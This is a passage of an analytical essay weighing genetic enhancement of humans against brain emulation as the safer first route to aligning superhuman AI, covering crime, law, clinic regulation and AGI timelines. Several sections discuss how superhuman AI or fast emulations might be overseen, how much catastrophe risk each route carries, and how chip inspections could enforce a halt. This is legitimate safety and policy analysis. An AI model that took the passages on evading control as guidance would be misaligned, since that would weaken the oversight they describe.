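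This seems to conflict with the earlier paper. For eight violent offences, Oleson and Chappell found that the high-IQ group reported more arrests than the comparison group, though fewer convictions. Both findings could be true if the high-IQ group committed more crimes, because it could then have more arrests in total despite a lower risk of arrest for each crime. For example, if the high-IQ group commits 100 robberies and the police make an arrest for 10% of them, there are ten arrests. If the comparison group commits 60 and the police make an arrest for 12%, there are about seven.

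The shortage of convictions is more striking because only the high-IQ group included prisoners, who presumably had convictions already. But intelligence may not fully explain it. Students at elite universities can often afford good lawyers, and a judge may spare them a sentence that another defendant would get because they seem to have a promising future.

Oleson's study has other weaknesses. Saxton notes that many of the differences were not statistically significant, because few people had committed the rarer crimes. The comparison group consisted of students on a distance-learning course who were well above average in intelligence, so the survey doesn't compare the gifted with typical people. Oleson had to estimate some participants' IQs from exam results, education or occupation. Nobody checked the confessions, so some people may have been boasting. According to Marvelli, Oleson suggests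 that crime might fall as intelligence increases through the ordinary range, then rise again at the top. That would fit both the records and the survey, but the survey is too weak to establish it.

None of this evidence covers people as intelligent as the more ambitious enhancement plans aim to produce. Oleson's high-IQ group was a little over three standard deviations above the mean, and Benson-Tilsen's target is seven, so the target is further from Oleson's participants than they are from an average person.

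Enhanced people would also grow up in different circumstances from today's geniuses. Oleson explains the results, according to Marvelli, by suggesting that people with extremely high IQs may feel isolated and have weak ties to the society around them. An enhanced child might have thousands of intellectual equals. In part 1, Benson-Tilsen speculates that gifted children without enough peers are drawn to powerful projects they can do alone, without anyone's permission, and that having many clever friends would make them more interested in working with others. If so, enhanced people might be easier to govern than today's geniuses. But strong ties to one another could replace ties to everyone else, which is how a close early cohort might become a problem.

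Intelligence probably lowers the chance of being caught, but it also raises the cost of punishment, because an able person has a better career to lose. Suppose an ordinary clerk has a 30% chance of being caught stealing $10,000 and would lose $50,000 if caught. The expected cost is $15,000, so under the simple deterrence model the theft isn't worth it. An enhanced clerk might have only a 10% chance of being caught but stand to lose $300,000. That raises the expected cost to $30,000, so the enhanced clerk has even less reason to steal the $10,000. But if this clerk found a way to steal $1 million that nobody else had thought of, a $30,000 expected cost would not deter the theft. Enhanced people might therefore commit less petty crime and still be more dangerous, because a few of them would find opportunities for enormous gains.

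### Different laws for people of different ability

One response is to punish enhanced offenders more severely. The law professor Susan Brenner, in *Humans and Humans+* (2013), expects enhanced people to count as legal persons without much debate, since they would still be human. She then asks whether the criminal law should hold them to a higher standard when they harm people who aren't enhanced, and finds three existing rules that legislators could adapt:

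- Statutory rape laws protect children from adults, whatever the child says about consent. A similar law could make any offence more serious whenever the offender was enhanced and the victim was not.
- US federal sentencing guidelines allow a longer sentence if the offender knew, or should have known, that the victim was unusually vulnerable. A court could treat an ordinary person as vulnerable to fraud by someone far cleverer.
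- Some courts have treated an attacker's hands as deadly weapons when the victim was much weaker, and some lawyers would hold martial arts experts to a higher standard in fights. Brenner thinks this principle could cover physically enhanced attackers but would be hard to extend to fraud.

Brenner is concerned more with fairness to victims than with deterrence. Heavier sentences would only partly restore governability, because they compensate poorly for a lower chance of being caught.

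These laws would also require courts to know who is enhanced. Brenner wonders whether people could tell by looking. Even a DNA test might not prove that someone was selected as an embryo, because a selected embryo has only genes that its parents could have passed on by chance. The court would need the clinic's records, and a clinic abroad might not hand them over. If the court tested the defendant's intelligence instead, it would have to justify either giving the same extra punishment to people born brilliant without enhancement or exempting them.

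Treating enhanced people harshly could also backfire. Brenner mentions *Amped*, a novel in which a court rules that people with intelligence-raising brain implants are too clever to make contracts with anyone else, so their leases become void and they can lose their homes. Deterrence works on able people largely because they have good lives to lose. If the law had already ruined those lives, they would have less reason to obey it.

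Special laws might also favour the enhanced. Brenner suggests that once enhanced people had enough power, they might impose extra penalties on ordinary people who harmed them, on the grounds that ordinary people were primitive and dangerous. Traditional Hindu law similarly set different punishments for the same crime depending on the castes of the offender and the victim.

The philosopher Daniel Wikler goes further and asks whether civil liberties depend on people having roughly equal mental ability. Most societies let adults make their own decisions about money, medicine and where to live, but restrict people with serious intellectual disabilities for their own good. In a passage that Brenner quotes, Wikler asks whether much cleverer people could use the same reasoning to restrict the average person.

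Competence can be seen as a threshold that society sets. Someone who can understand a lease is competent to sign it, and a lawyer who understands it better has no right to sign on their behalf. Enhancing some people would therefore not in itself make anyone else incompetent, but it could lead to changes that raise the threshold. A person who manages well on a farm may be unable to cope alone in a large city. Similarly, if enhanced people became the majority, they might design leases, pensions and medical choices to suit themselves, and ordinary adults might then really be unable to manage them.

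A liberal could reply that restrictions on freedom are meant to protect people who can't make decisions, and ordinary adults can. If the enhanced majority made contracts that only they could understand, they should write simpler ones. This is persuasive as a moral argument, but ordinary people would depend on the majority accepting it, and Hume doubted that a much weaker group could rely on anything more than the stronger group's kindness.

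### Controlling the clinics

Governments may find it easier to control enhancement than enhanced people. Most countries that have addressed heritable editing, in which the changes pass to future generations, forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Kornienko describes the practice as banned worldwide, which is a slight overstatement because no treaty binds every country and some countries have no law on the subject. In the United States, Congress has used its annual spending laws since 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of heritable editing, so a company can't get the approval it would need.

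The rules on embryo selection are much looser. No US federal law limits which traits parents may select for, so a company like Nucleus can sell predictions of intelligence. Britain allows clinics to test embryos only for serious conditions that its regulator has approved. But anyone who obtained the raw genetic data from their embryos could send it to a company abroad and get a ranking back.

Two cases show how people can get around stricter rules. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. The punishment may have deterred others, but the girls had already been born. In 2016 a New York fertility doctor announced the birth of a boy who carried a small amount of DNA from a third person, an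 egg donor. US regulators hadn't approved the technique, so the doctor transferred the embryo to the mother's womb in Mexico.

One determined doctor could not achieve strong enhancement alone. In the comments on part 2, Benson-Tilsen guesses that a project with between $200 million and $1 billion could plausibly have the technology ready in five to ten years. A commenter replies that such a project would be best located in a country advanced enough for biomedical research but small enough to welcome the investment and leave the project alone, and suggests Singapore or Costa Rica. Many billionaires and nearly all governments could afford a project of that size, while mapping one human brain at present prices would cost over $8 trillion. A ban on enhancement would therefore have to restrain far more potential violators than a ban on emulation would at today's costs.

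Those violators would wait a long time for results, though. Parents can travel to a permissive country for treatment, but they usually come home with one baby, who needs two decades to grow up. A stolen emulation could cross that border as a file and start work as soon as it reached a large enough computer. Police who discovered an illegal clinic after five years could close it before any of its patients' children had finished primary school.

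Some supporters of enhancement want to limit the state's control. *The principle of genomic liberty* proposes that parents have a right to choose their children's genomes, much as they have a right to free speech. It allows exceptions, several of which would make enhanced people easier to govern. A state could ban choices that were clearly very unsafe, including traits far outside the human range, or that seriously endangered other people, such as a genome that made extreme psychopathy likely. It could also ban making children so obedient that they couldn't say anything without an order. That ban would stop a dictator from breeding loyal servants only if someone other than the dictator enforced it.

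The proposal also relies on children growing up and saying whether their parents chose well, so that later parents can learn from them. This works if enhancement proceeds cautiously, one generation at a time, but it would be too slow for a programme that produced thousands of children before the oldest could give an opinion.

### If everyone has access

The most general reply to these worries is to make enhancement available to everyone. In the tax example, the officials stay ahead if they improve as much as the advisers do. Benson-Tilsen assumes open access throughout part 2, partly because he thinks reserving enhancement for people someone considers virtuous would be wrong and impractical. Kornienko expects the price to fall, as it has for most technologies, and notes that many European countries already provide expensive treatments through public health systems.

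Low prices might not be enough to prevent a divide. *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement* (Bognar, 2025) describes how an enhanced elite and a large underclass could emerge even in a decent liberal democracy, because of social distrust, cognitive biases and people's resistance to knowledge. Parents who distrusted doctors or the government might refuse a treatment that was safe and free, and their children would grow up without it. Forcing them to accept it would be worse, and the genomic liberty proposal gives parents a very strong right to refuse. But if most people accept enhancement and a minority doesn't, the minority ends up in the position that Wikler described. Wide access protects the majority from a clever few much better than it protects the people who are left out.

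Enhancement also takes a long time to reach the people who enforce the law. Suppose every baby born from a certain year onward is enhanced, police officers work from age 22 to 60, and there are equal numbers of people at every age.

| Years since universal enhancement began | Enhanced share of people aged 18 to 35 | Enhanced share of police officers |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 24% | 0% |
| 30 | 71% | 21% |
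| 35 | 100% | 34% |
| 41 | 100% | 50% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

People commit most of their crimes when young, so enhanced offenders would appear well before most of the police were enhanced. Enhanced people would take even longer to replace senior judges and ministers. From roughly year 27 to year 41, most young adults would be enhanced but most police officers would not.

The gap is less serious than it looks, because a police force doesn't need every officer to be brilliant. Ordinary officers could handle burglaries and traffic while enhanced recruits worked on the cases only they could follow. Even if only 1% of the population were enhanced, they could largely police one another, as long as enough of them joined the police. A country of ten million with 10,000 officers would have 100,000 enhanced people and, if they joined the police at the same rate as everyone else, 100 enhanced officers.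 If 1% of the enhanced committed serious crimes, each enhanced officer would have ten offenders to catch, the same caseload ordinary officers would have if ordinary people offended at that rate.

That balance depends on how many enhanced people join the police. If banks and technology companies paid so well that only ten did, each officer would have 100 offenders to catch. Benson-Tilsen similarly says that society rewards people for what is profitable now and seldom for protecting others in the long run. A government that wanted enhanced people to police one another would have to pay them well and promote them early, perhaps ahead of older officers.

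A government that relied on enhanced investigators would also need a way to tell whether they were doing the job honestly. Ordinary ministers might not understand an enhanced detective's evidence any better than they understood the crime. They could ask several enhanced investigators from different families and schools to check it separately, and give them a reason to expose each other's mistakes. Governments already do this when they ask rival scientists to review a claim that no minister could assess. It works as long as the experts don't all want to hide the same thing.

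## Whether governability makes enhancement the safer first route

Even if police, courts and rival experts could check enhanced humans better than emulations, enhancement would not necessarily be the safer first route. Supporters of the human-first route hope smarter minds will make superhuman AI safe. The route fails if it produces people nobody can stop, but it also fails if it produces well-behaved people who arrive too late to do so, or who build the dangerous AI themselves.

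### The case for enhancement first

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for human enhancement in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think today's AI researchers can't tell whether they have solved the alignment problem, much as alchemists couldn't tell whether they were close to making gold. Researchers may get only one attempt at aligning a superhuman AI, so they can't wait for experiments to correct them. Einstein, however, worked out general relativity from very little evidence, long before satellite clocks made its effects obvious. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein would notice when they were fooling themselves, and would expect an idea to work only when it really would.

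Enhanced people would need to be clever enough to design an AI deliberately, instead of growing one through training as companies do now, but they would not need to be superintelligent. Because this increase in intelligence is modest, Yudkowsky and Soares expect enhanced people's emotions and motives to stay much like everyone else's. They consider worries about a power grab reasonable, but think the problem is manageable if the people start out visibly altruistic, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution.

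The first two conditions are hard to meet with the methods that seem most likely to work. Nobody can tell whether an embryo will be altruistic. A project could raise thousands of enhanced children and recruit the kindest when they grew up, but the others would be just as clever and would work elsewhere. Adults with a long record of generosity would be better candidates, but nobody knows how to enhance adults. In an *FAQ* on whether enhancement would come too late, Benson-Tilsen (2026) expects adult methods to take decades without a huge research effort, partly because a year-long trial on one volunteer yields a single data point.

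Raising intelligence gradually could also take many decades. If each generation gained 15 IQ points and generations came 25 years apart, the total gain would first exceed 50 points in the fourth generation, born 75 years after the first.

### The case for emulation first

Salamon, presenting joint work with Shulman, starts from the danger that two countries racing to build superhuman AI will each be tempted to skip safety work. Salamon puts the American lead in building the atomic bomb at four years. If a project achieved emulation with a similar lead and could run its researchers at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years for safety work before the rival caught up.

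Fast emulated researchers would also find it easier to keep up with computers. If an experimental AI takes one second to plan its next move, a human overseer has one second to react, while an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed experiences that second as nearly 17 minutes. Salamon mentions Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. This law would stop applying to emulations, because they would speed up along with their computers.

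But slow computers also delay experiments. If training an AI takes three months, the emulations wait 250 subjective years for the result. A four-year lead would give them 4,000 subjective years to think, but time for only 16 such runs in a row. The extra thinking time might be enough if alignment is mostly a theoretical problem, but it would help much less if progress depends on experiments.

The lead also shrinks at the speeds engineers can foresee. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the limit at about five times human speed, so an emulation would experience 20 years of subjective time in four calendar years. Running one emulation for those four years at $40,000 an hour would cost $1.4 billion and yield about 175,000 subjective hours. The same money would buy seven million hours of work from human experts at $200 an hour.

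An emulated researcher would also have to stay sane. According to the same analysis, if the rules for how its neural connections change were slightly wrong, the emulation might resemble someone after years of drug use, recognisable but with altered moods and ways of learning. Salamon's project would need those rules to be right for thousands of subjective years, and no human mind has lasted much longer than a century.

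### The case for neither

Baum doubts that anyone should make emulations until people understand the risks better. In Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, he worries most that emulations might not be conscious. If they replaced biological humans, the world could lose all the experiences that make life worth living, even if every emulation obeyed the law. He also points out that emulations crowded into a few giant cities would be very vulnerable in a war. He sees a case for holding back research in fields such as brain imaging, though he thinks the benefits of this research probably outweigh the risks for now.

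In an online debate about pausing AI, one participant ranked a moratorium far above uploading, and uploading somewhat above AI made by machine learning. The participant feared accidents more than bad intentions, because even the kindest human, given enormous power and left running for millions of subjective years, might eventually make an irreversible mistake. If the chance of such a mistake were one in 10,000 per subjective year, the risk would be about 0.4% over a 40-year career and 33% over Salamon's 4,000 years.

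Another participant replied that a far more capable mind should also be far better at avoiding mistakes. This participant added that if even an improved human was too dangerous, alignment looked hopeless and a temporary pause would only delay the disaster. The first participant agreed about temporary pauses and wanted the moratorium to last indefinitely or until the world democratically accepted the remaining risk.

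An indefinite moratorium has dangers too. In *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, the discussion of Faggella's interview with Yudkowsky, the commenter who preferred emulation argued that during a pause of several generations, modern technology might make regimes like North Korea's permanent, and more countries could fall under them. The commenter who works on gene editing answered that the world has been getting more democratic and saw no sign that present technology favours dictators. But the past is probably not a good guide to a century of improving surveillance.

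### Dangerous work that breaks no law

Courts and police can only stop what the law forbids. If building more powerful AI is legal, a law-abiding enhanced graduate can join an AI company and help build the AI that supporters of the human-first route fear.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* divides AI research into "Red" work, which uses big training runs and a lot of money, and "Blue" work, which develops new theoretical ideas and needs little more than an ordinary computer. Benson-Tilsen expects enhancement to speed up Blue research more than Red, and regulators would find Blue research harder to detect or even define. Red research needs data centres that inspectors can find, but the companies doing it could offer enhanced graduates very high salaries.

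Alignment research might gain less than either. It offers few informative experiments, and its ideas often show what won't work instead of leading to new methods. Researchers also have to understand many known obstacles before they can contribute, so the work is harder to divide among many fairly clever people, and the field would benefit mainly from a few extremely clever ones.

Suppose that at today's pace dangerous AI is 20 years away and a way of aligning it is 40 years away. A ban on dangerous AI would then have to last 20 years. If enhanced researchers doubled the speed of both, dangerous AI would be 10 years away and alignment 20, so the ban would need to last only 10 years. Even if AI research tripled in speed while alignment research only doubled, the ban would need to last about 13 years. Enhancement would therefore shorten the ban the world needs, provided the ban held against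 much cleverer people who wanted to break it.

Many enhanced people might not want to break restrictions on AI research. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen argues that cleverer AI researchers would see the danger sooner, just as someone who understands exponential growth worries about a pandemic after the first thousand cases. Ordinary researchers would also find it harder to dismiss warnings from people who were obviously cleverer and better informed.

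A commenter on part 2 doubts this, estimating that about 11 million people have IQs above 145 and that almost none of them are doing anything about the risk from AI. The commenter cut the figure to 7.5 million after another reader objected to its assumptions, but the argument holds with either number. Many of those people may know little about AI, or may have heard the arguments and rejected them. Still, their inaction is a reason not to assume that a higher IQ would bring better judgement about which projects are too dangerous to start.

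### The useful properties are the dangerous ones

An enhanced person's long childhood and ordinary speed make her easier to govern, but they also limit how much research she can do. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment would take a large number of enhanced researchers many years, perhaps decades.

Restricting emulations would remove their usefulness in the same way. If a government capped them at human speed, Salamon's four-year lead would last only four subjective years. If it also banned copying, the project would have only as many researchers as it had volunteers. To get 4,000 years of work, the government would have to permit fast emulations and then trust overseers who ran equally fast.

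At 2026 prices, enhanced humans would do more research than emulations and be easier to check. One per cent of the world's suitable chips could run about 20 emulations, which at five times human speed would do 100 subjective years of work per calendar year. A group of 1,000 enhanced adults would do 1,000 years of work in the same time. The enhanced adults would probably also be much more capable, since an emulation starts out no cleverer than the person whose brain it copies.

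The comparison is unfair to emulation, though, because it would take at least two decades to produce those 1,000 adults. If hardware had improved enough by then to run 20 emulations at 1,000 times human speed, they would produce 20,000 subjective years of work per calendar year. A government would then have to choose between emulations, which would be more useful, and enhanced humans, who would be easier to govern.

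### When one route leads to the other

Whichever route came first might soon lead to the other. Enhanced neuroscientists could solve the problems that now prevent emulation, and the world would then have to govern emulations too. Enhancement would at least have given governments time to prepare, for example by making processor time hard to steal, as Eckersley and Sandberg recommend. Emulations could also design better genomes for embryos, but the children would still need 20 calendar years to grow up, which an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience as 20,000 years.

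Emulations might also build AI, which is why Salamon considers emulation an unstable stage. *Superintelligence 27*, an online summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, calls the arrival of AI after emulation a second transition. Bostrom thinks this transition would be less explosive than a direct jump to AI, because the emulations would already be fast and numerous. He also thinks an AI is probably easier to control when its abilities are closer to those of its controllers. But society would have to survive both transitions, and he finds it unclear whether the two together would be safer than a direct jump.

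The total risk on either route is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

where a is the chance that the smarter humans cause a catastrophe and b is the chance that AI does so later. Suppose, purely for illustration, that going straight to AI carries a 40% risk, that a is 5% for enhanced humans, and that a is 15% for emulations. Enhancement then reduces the total risk only if it brings b below about 37%, while emulation has to bring b below about 29%.

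Greater governability lowers *a*, so enhancement does not have to reduce *b* as much. But suppose enhanced researchers reduced *b* to 30%, and emulated researchers, with far more subjective time, reduced it to 15%. The total would be about 34% with enhancement and 28% with emulation, so emulation would be safer despite being less governable.

Research on emulation can also raise b before anyone has emulated a person. Salamon notes that faster computers, better brain imaging and a better understanding of neurons would also help people build brain-like AI. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* gives the example of cortical columns, small repeating groups of cells in the brain's outer layer, whose algorithms engineers might copy into an AI long before they could emulate a whole mind. Embryo editing gives AI developers nothing comparable to copy. This is one of the better reasons to prefer enhancement,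 but it would hold even if emulations were easy to police.

### Who applies the checks

A government can use complete control over its cleverest citizens for terrible ends. Soviet police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937, and he designed a bomber while imprisoned. Having one body made him easy to confine, but his confinement served Stalin's regime. A regime that wanted superhuman AI before its rivals could treat enhanced computer scientists the same way. In that case the world would be safer if they were harder to govern, because they could escape or refuse to work.

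Officials also have to recognise which projects are dangerous. Suppose they could stop 95% of the dangerous projects they identified among enhanced humans, but only 50% among emulations. If they identified 90% of all dangerous projects, they would stop about 86% of those among enhanced humans and 45% of those among emulations. If they identified only 10%, they would stop 9.5% and 5%. A government that identified only 10% would therefore gain far more from learning to spot dangerous projects than from governing enhanced humans instead of emulations.

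Yudkowsky and Soares's well-designed institution is meant to deal with such problems, but somebody has to design it, choose its members and protect it from politicians who want faster results. The enhanced researchers could help only after they had grown up, and by then the institution would already have chosen them.

### If AI development continues

By December 2026, the prospects for a slow route looked poor. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, written that year, forecasts AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. Even if the strongest kind of embryo enhancement had existed then, a child conceived that month would not turn 22 until 2049.

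Benson-Tilsen argues in the *FAQ* against confidence in short AGI timelines. He thinks current AI has mostly absorbed skills that humans demonstrated in its training data, and still lags behind people at learning from few examples and forming new concepts. He accepts that if AGI arrives within 15 years, enhancing embryos will be "almost totally useless" for this purpose.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that enhancement can't run alongside AI development. They think that even if weaker AI systems helped doctors produce people far smarter than Einstein, those people probably couldn't align a superhuman AI under the pressure of an arms race. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* compares augmented humans to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to compete with the Model T.

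The table gives the chance that nobody has built superhuman AI after a given number of years, assuming the chance of someone building it is the same every year. Twenty years is roughly the minimum for a child to grow up, 30 allows time to develop the technology first, and 40 gives the first enhanced researchers a decade to work.

| Chance of superhuman AI each year | None after 20 years | None after 30 years | None after 40 years |
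|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 74% | 67% |
| 5% | 36% | 21% | 13% |
| 10% | 12% | 4% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Benson-Tilsen uses similar arithmetic to argue for starting now. If enhanced people could make the world safe after 40 years instead of 50, they would prevent any catastrophe that AI would otherwise cause in that decade. This would reduce the total risk by about five percentage points if the chance of AGI is 5% each year, and by about one point if it is 10%. Even one point would be worth a great deal of money. But if most of the danger comes early, with a 90% chance of AGI in the first ten years and 5% a year afterwards, the reduction is only about 0.9 points. The calculation also assumes that the enhanced people succeed.

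Emulation would probably be too late as well. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a way to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* quotes an estimate from Max Schons that the first human emulation could come by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, though it might take 20 to 50 years longer. With AGI's help, it might take as little as six months, but it seems more likely to take over a year because technicians would still have to grow neurons, test the method on mice and scan a human brain.

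Using early AGI to develop emulations would be much faster than raising an enhanced child, and a commenter on *We have to Upgrade* thinks it is a relatively promising project. But the companies that owned the AGI would have to pause improvements to it while they waited for the emulation. Neither emulation nor enhancement is likely to help unless someone stops improving AGI.

### If governments halt AI development

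A long halt on building superhuman AI would give both enhancement and emulation time to work, and would also weaken Salamon's case for speed. Four thousand subjective years of research are most valuable to a project whose rival is four years behind. If no one may build superhuman AI for 50 years, human researchers also have 50 years to make progress, so there is less reason to accept the dangers of fast, copyable minds.

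The halt would have to last, though. If it had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 45% chance of lasting 40 years. With a 5% annual chance of collapse, that would fall to 13%. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* thinks alignment research and human enhancement would need about 20 years of delay, and that extending the delay is easier than shortening the research.

People who disagree about enhancement can still agree on halting AI. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest stopping AI first and arguing later about whether to ban or subsidise enhancement. That makes political sense, but every year spent arguing delays the first enhanced adults by a year. *New cause area*, which argues for funding enhancement, agrees that a pause is the top priority but adds that "in the long run, you still need an out". Without a plan for solving alignment, a 40-year pause could end with the world no better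 prepared than when it began.

A halt would also change which minds were easier to govern. To enforce it, inspectors would have to know where the world's advanced chips were and what they were running. The same inspectors could find unlicensed emulations, at least while each one needed thousands of chips, and could enforce limits on speed and copying. They would have much more trouble with an enhanced theorist working on a new kind of AI with a notebook and an ordinary computer than with an emulation of the same theorist, which would run on hardware they could inspect.
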